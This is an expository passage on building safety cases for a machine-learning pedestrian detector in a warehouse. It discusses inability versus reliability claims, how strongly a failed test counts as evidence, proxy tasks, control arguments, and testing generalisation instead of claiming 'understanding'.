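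*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The case was built with AMLAS, which calls for 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence. A benchmark score would provide at most a small part of one of them.

### Showing that a model can, and that it cannot

The company needs to show that the model reliably does something, whereas safety cases for the most advanced AI systems often try to show that a model cannot do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. When AISI began its work on safety cases, it noted that the models of the time were not capable enough to pose certain severe risks, including an irreversible loss of human control.

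The warehouse could also need an inability claim. Suppose the company promises its staff that the model cannot read the names on their badges. To test this, it sends the model 100 camera images and asks for the names, and the model gets every one wrong.

A single correct name would have disproved the claim. The 100 failures are much weaker evidence for it, because the model might read the names from a cropped image or with a better prompt. Changing the prompt can have a very large effect, as it did when Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 describe each odd picture before they gave the model a false caption.

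The strength of this evidence depends on how good the test is at bringing out an ability that exists. Call the probability that it does so *e*. A model without the ability always fails, while a model with it fails with probability 1 − *e*. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model has the ability despite failing is

(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

| Chance that the test reveals an existing ability | Chance that a model that failed still has it |
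|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the prompt is careless, a failed test is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on examples of the task and testing it again. They warn that this can also miss an ability, for example if there are too few examples or the model would succeed by a different method. They also want a margin of safety. The model's failure to read distant badges is stronger evidence of inability if it also cannot read a badge that fills the whole image. The company would have to repeat the tests after each update, since a newer version might succeed.

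For the stopping function, by contrast, if the model misses people with the prompt that the trucks will use, the claim that it reliably detects them is false, even though a better prompt might have worked. The company could adopt the better prompt, but it would then have a new system to test.

The two kinds of claim also need different test tasks. Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues both base inability arguments on proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous activity. A good proxy is a task the model *must* be able to do in order to carry out the dangerous activity, so that failing it rules the danger out. To show that a model can be relied on, the tester needs a task at least as demanding as the real one, so that passing it is enough. Visual benchmark questions are usually better suited to showing inability. For example, recognising whether a photograph contains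 a person is necessary for protecting people at a crossing, but a model that can do this may still stop the truck too late.

The company could blur the badges before the images reach the model, which is easier than proving that the model could not read them in any image. Clymer and colleagues call a safety case of this kind a control argument. It still depends on what the model is unable to do, but only under the restrictions placed on it. The company would need evidence that the software blurs every badge and that the model cannot read a blurred one.

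### Whether the case needs the word "understanding"

One view is that a safety case should claim only bounded, measured performance. The company would state that the model misses no more than a given share of people under listed conditions, and would leave open whether it understands anything. This follows Hawkins and colleagues, who hold that safety generally cannot be measured directly in a model and has to be translated into properties that can be. An assessor can check a claimed miss rate, which a single bad week of footage could disprove, but has no comparable way to check a claim that the model "understands".

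The opposing view is that trusting a machine in situations nobody listed means trusting that it grasps what is going on. A human guard whose only instruction is to keep trucks from hitting people would stop a truck for a colleague lying under a tarpaulin, although nobody mentioned tarpaulins. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and the explicit requirements that engineers use to build and test it. The gap widens when a machine takes over perception and decisions from a person, and a complete list of requirements is very hard to write for an open environment. UL 4600's scope includes a fire scene where a crowd fills the street among hoses and burning debris, and injured people are calling for driverless taxis.

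Narrowing the scope of a safety case does not avoid the problem, as the snow example in UL 4600 shows. The company can exclude visitors from that scope, but a visitor may still walk in.

The company can estimate how often new kinds of event will occur, using a formula due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose the company records 2,000 occasions on which someone was at risk and finds 14 kinds that occurred only once. About 14/2,000, or 0.7%, of future occasions will then be of a new kind, which is 70 a year. If the model missed half of those, it would miss 35 people a year, more than the 30 that 1,000 trials without a miss allows. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort the events and is valid only if the warehouse doesn't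 change, but it shows that rare situations can make up much of the risk.

So the second view is right that the case needs a claim about unforeseen situations, but the company can claim generalisation rather than understanding, and test it. It could withhold every image of people in lifting baskets or carrying large boxes from whoever chooses the prompt and settings, then measure the miss rate on those images. This would show how the model handles situations its operators did not prepare for, although the supplier may have trained it on similar ones. Adding the claim that the model "understands the scene" would give an assessor nothing more to check for defeaters.

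ISO 21448 uses a related term in defining its scope as functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety". This is a reason to test whether a system recognises and anticipates danger. The introduction to the 2022 edition also calls for a proper understanding of the system's behaviour and limits, but by the user rather than the system.

The company can also make the system depend less on how well the model interprets unusual scenes. The truck could move only when the model reports that the crossing is clear, instead of stopping only when it reports a person. A tarpaulin of uncertain shape would then stop the truck, even if the model failed to detect someone under it. This rule would also cause more false stops. With 600 truck passages a day, a false-stop rate of 1% means six needless stops, and a rate of 20% means 120. Staff who have to restart a truck 120 times a day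 may well switch the system off, so the safety case needs evidence about false stops as well as misses.
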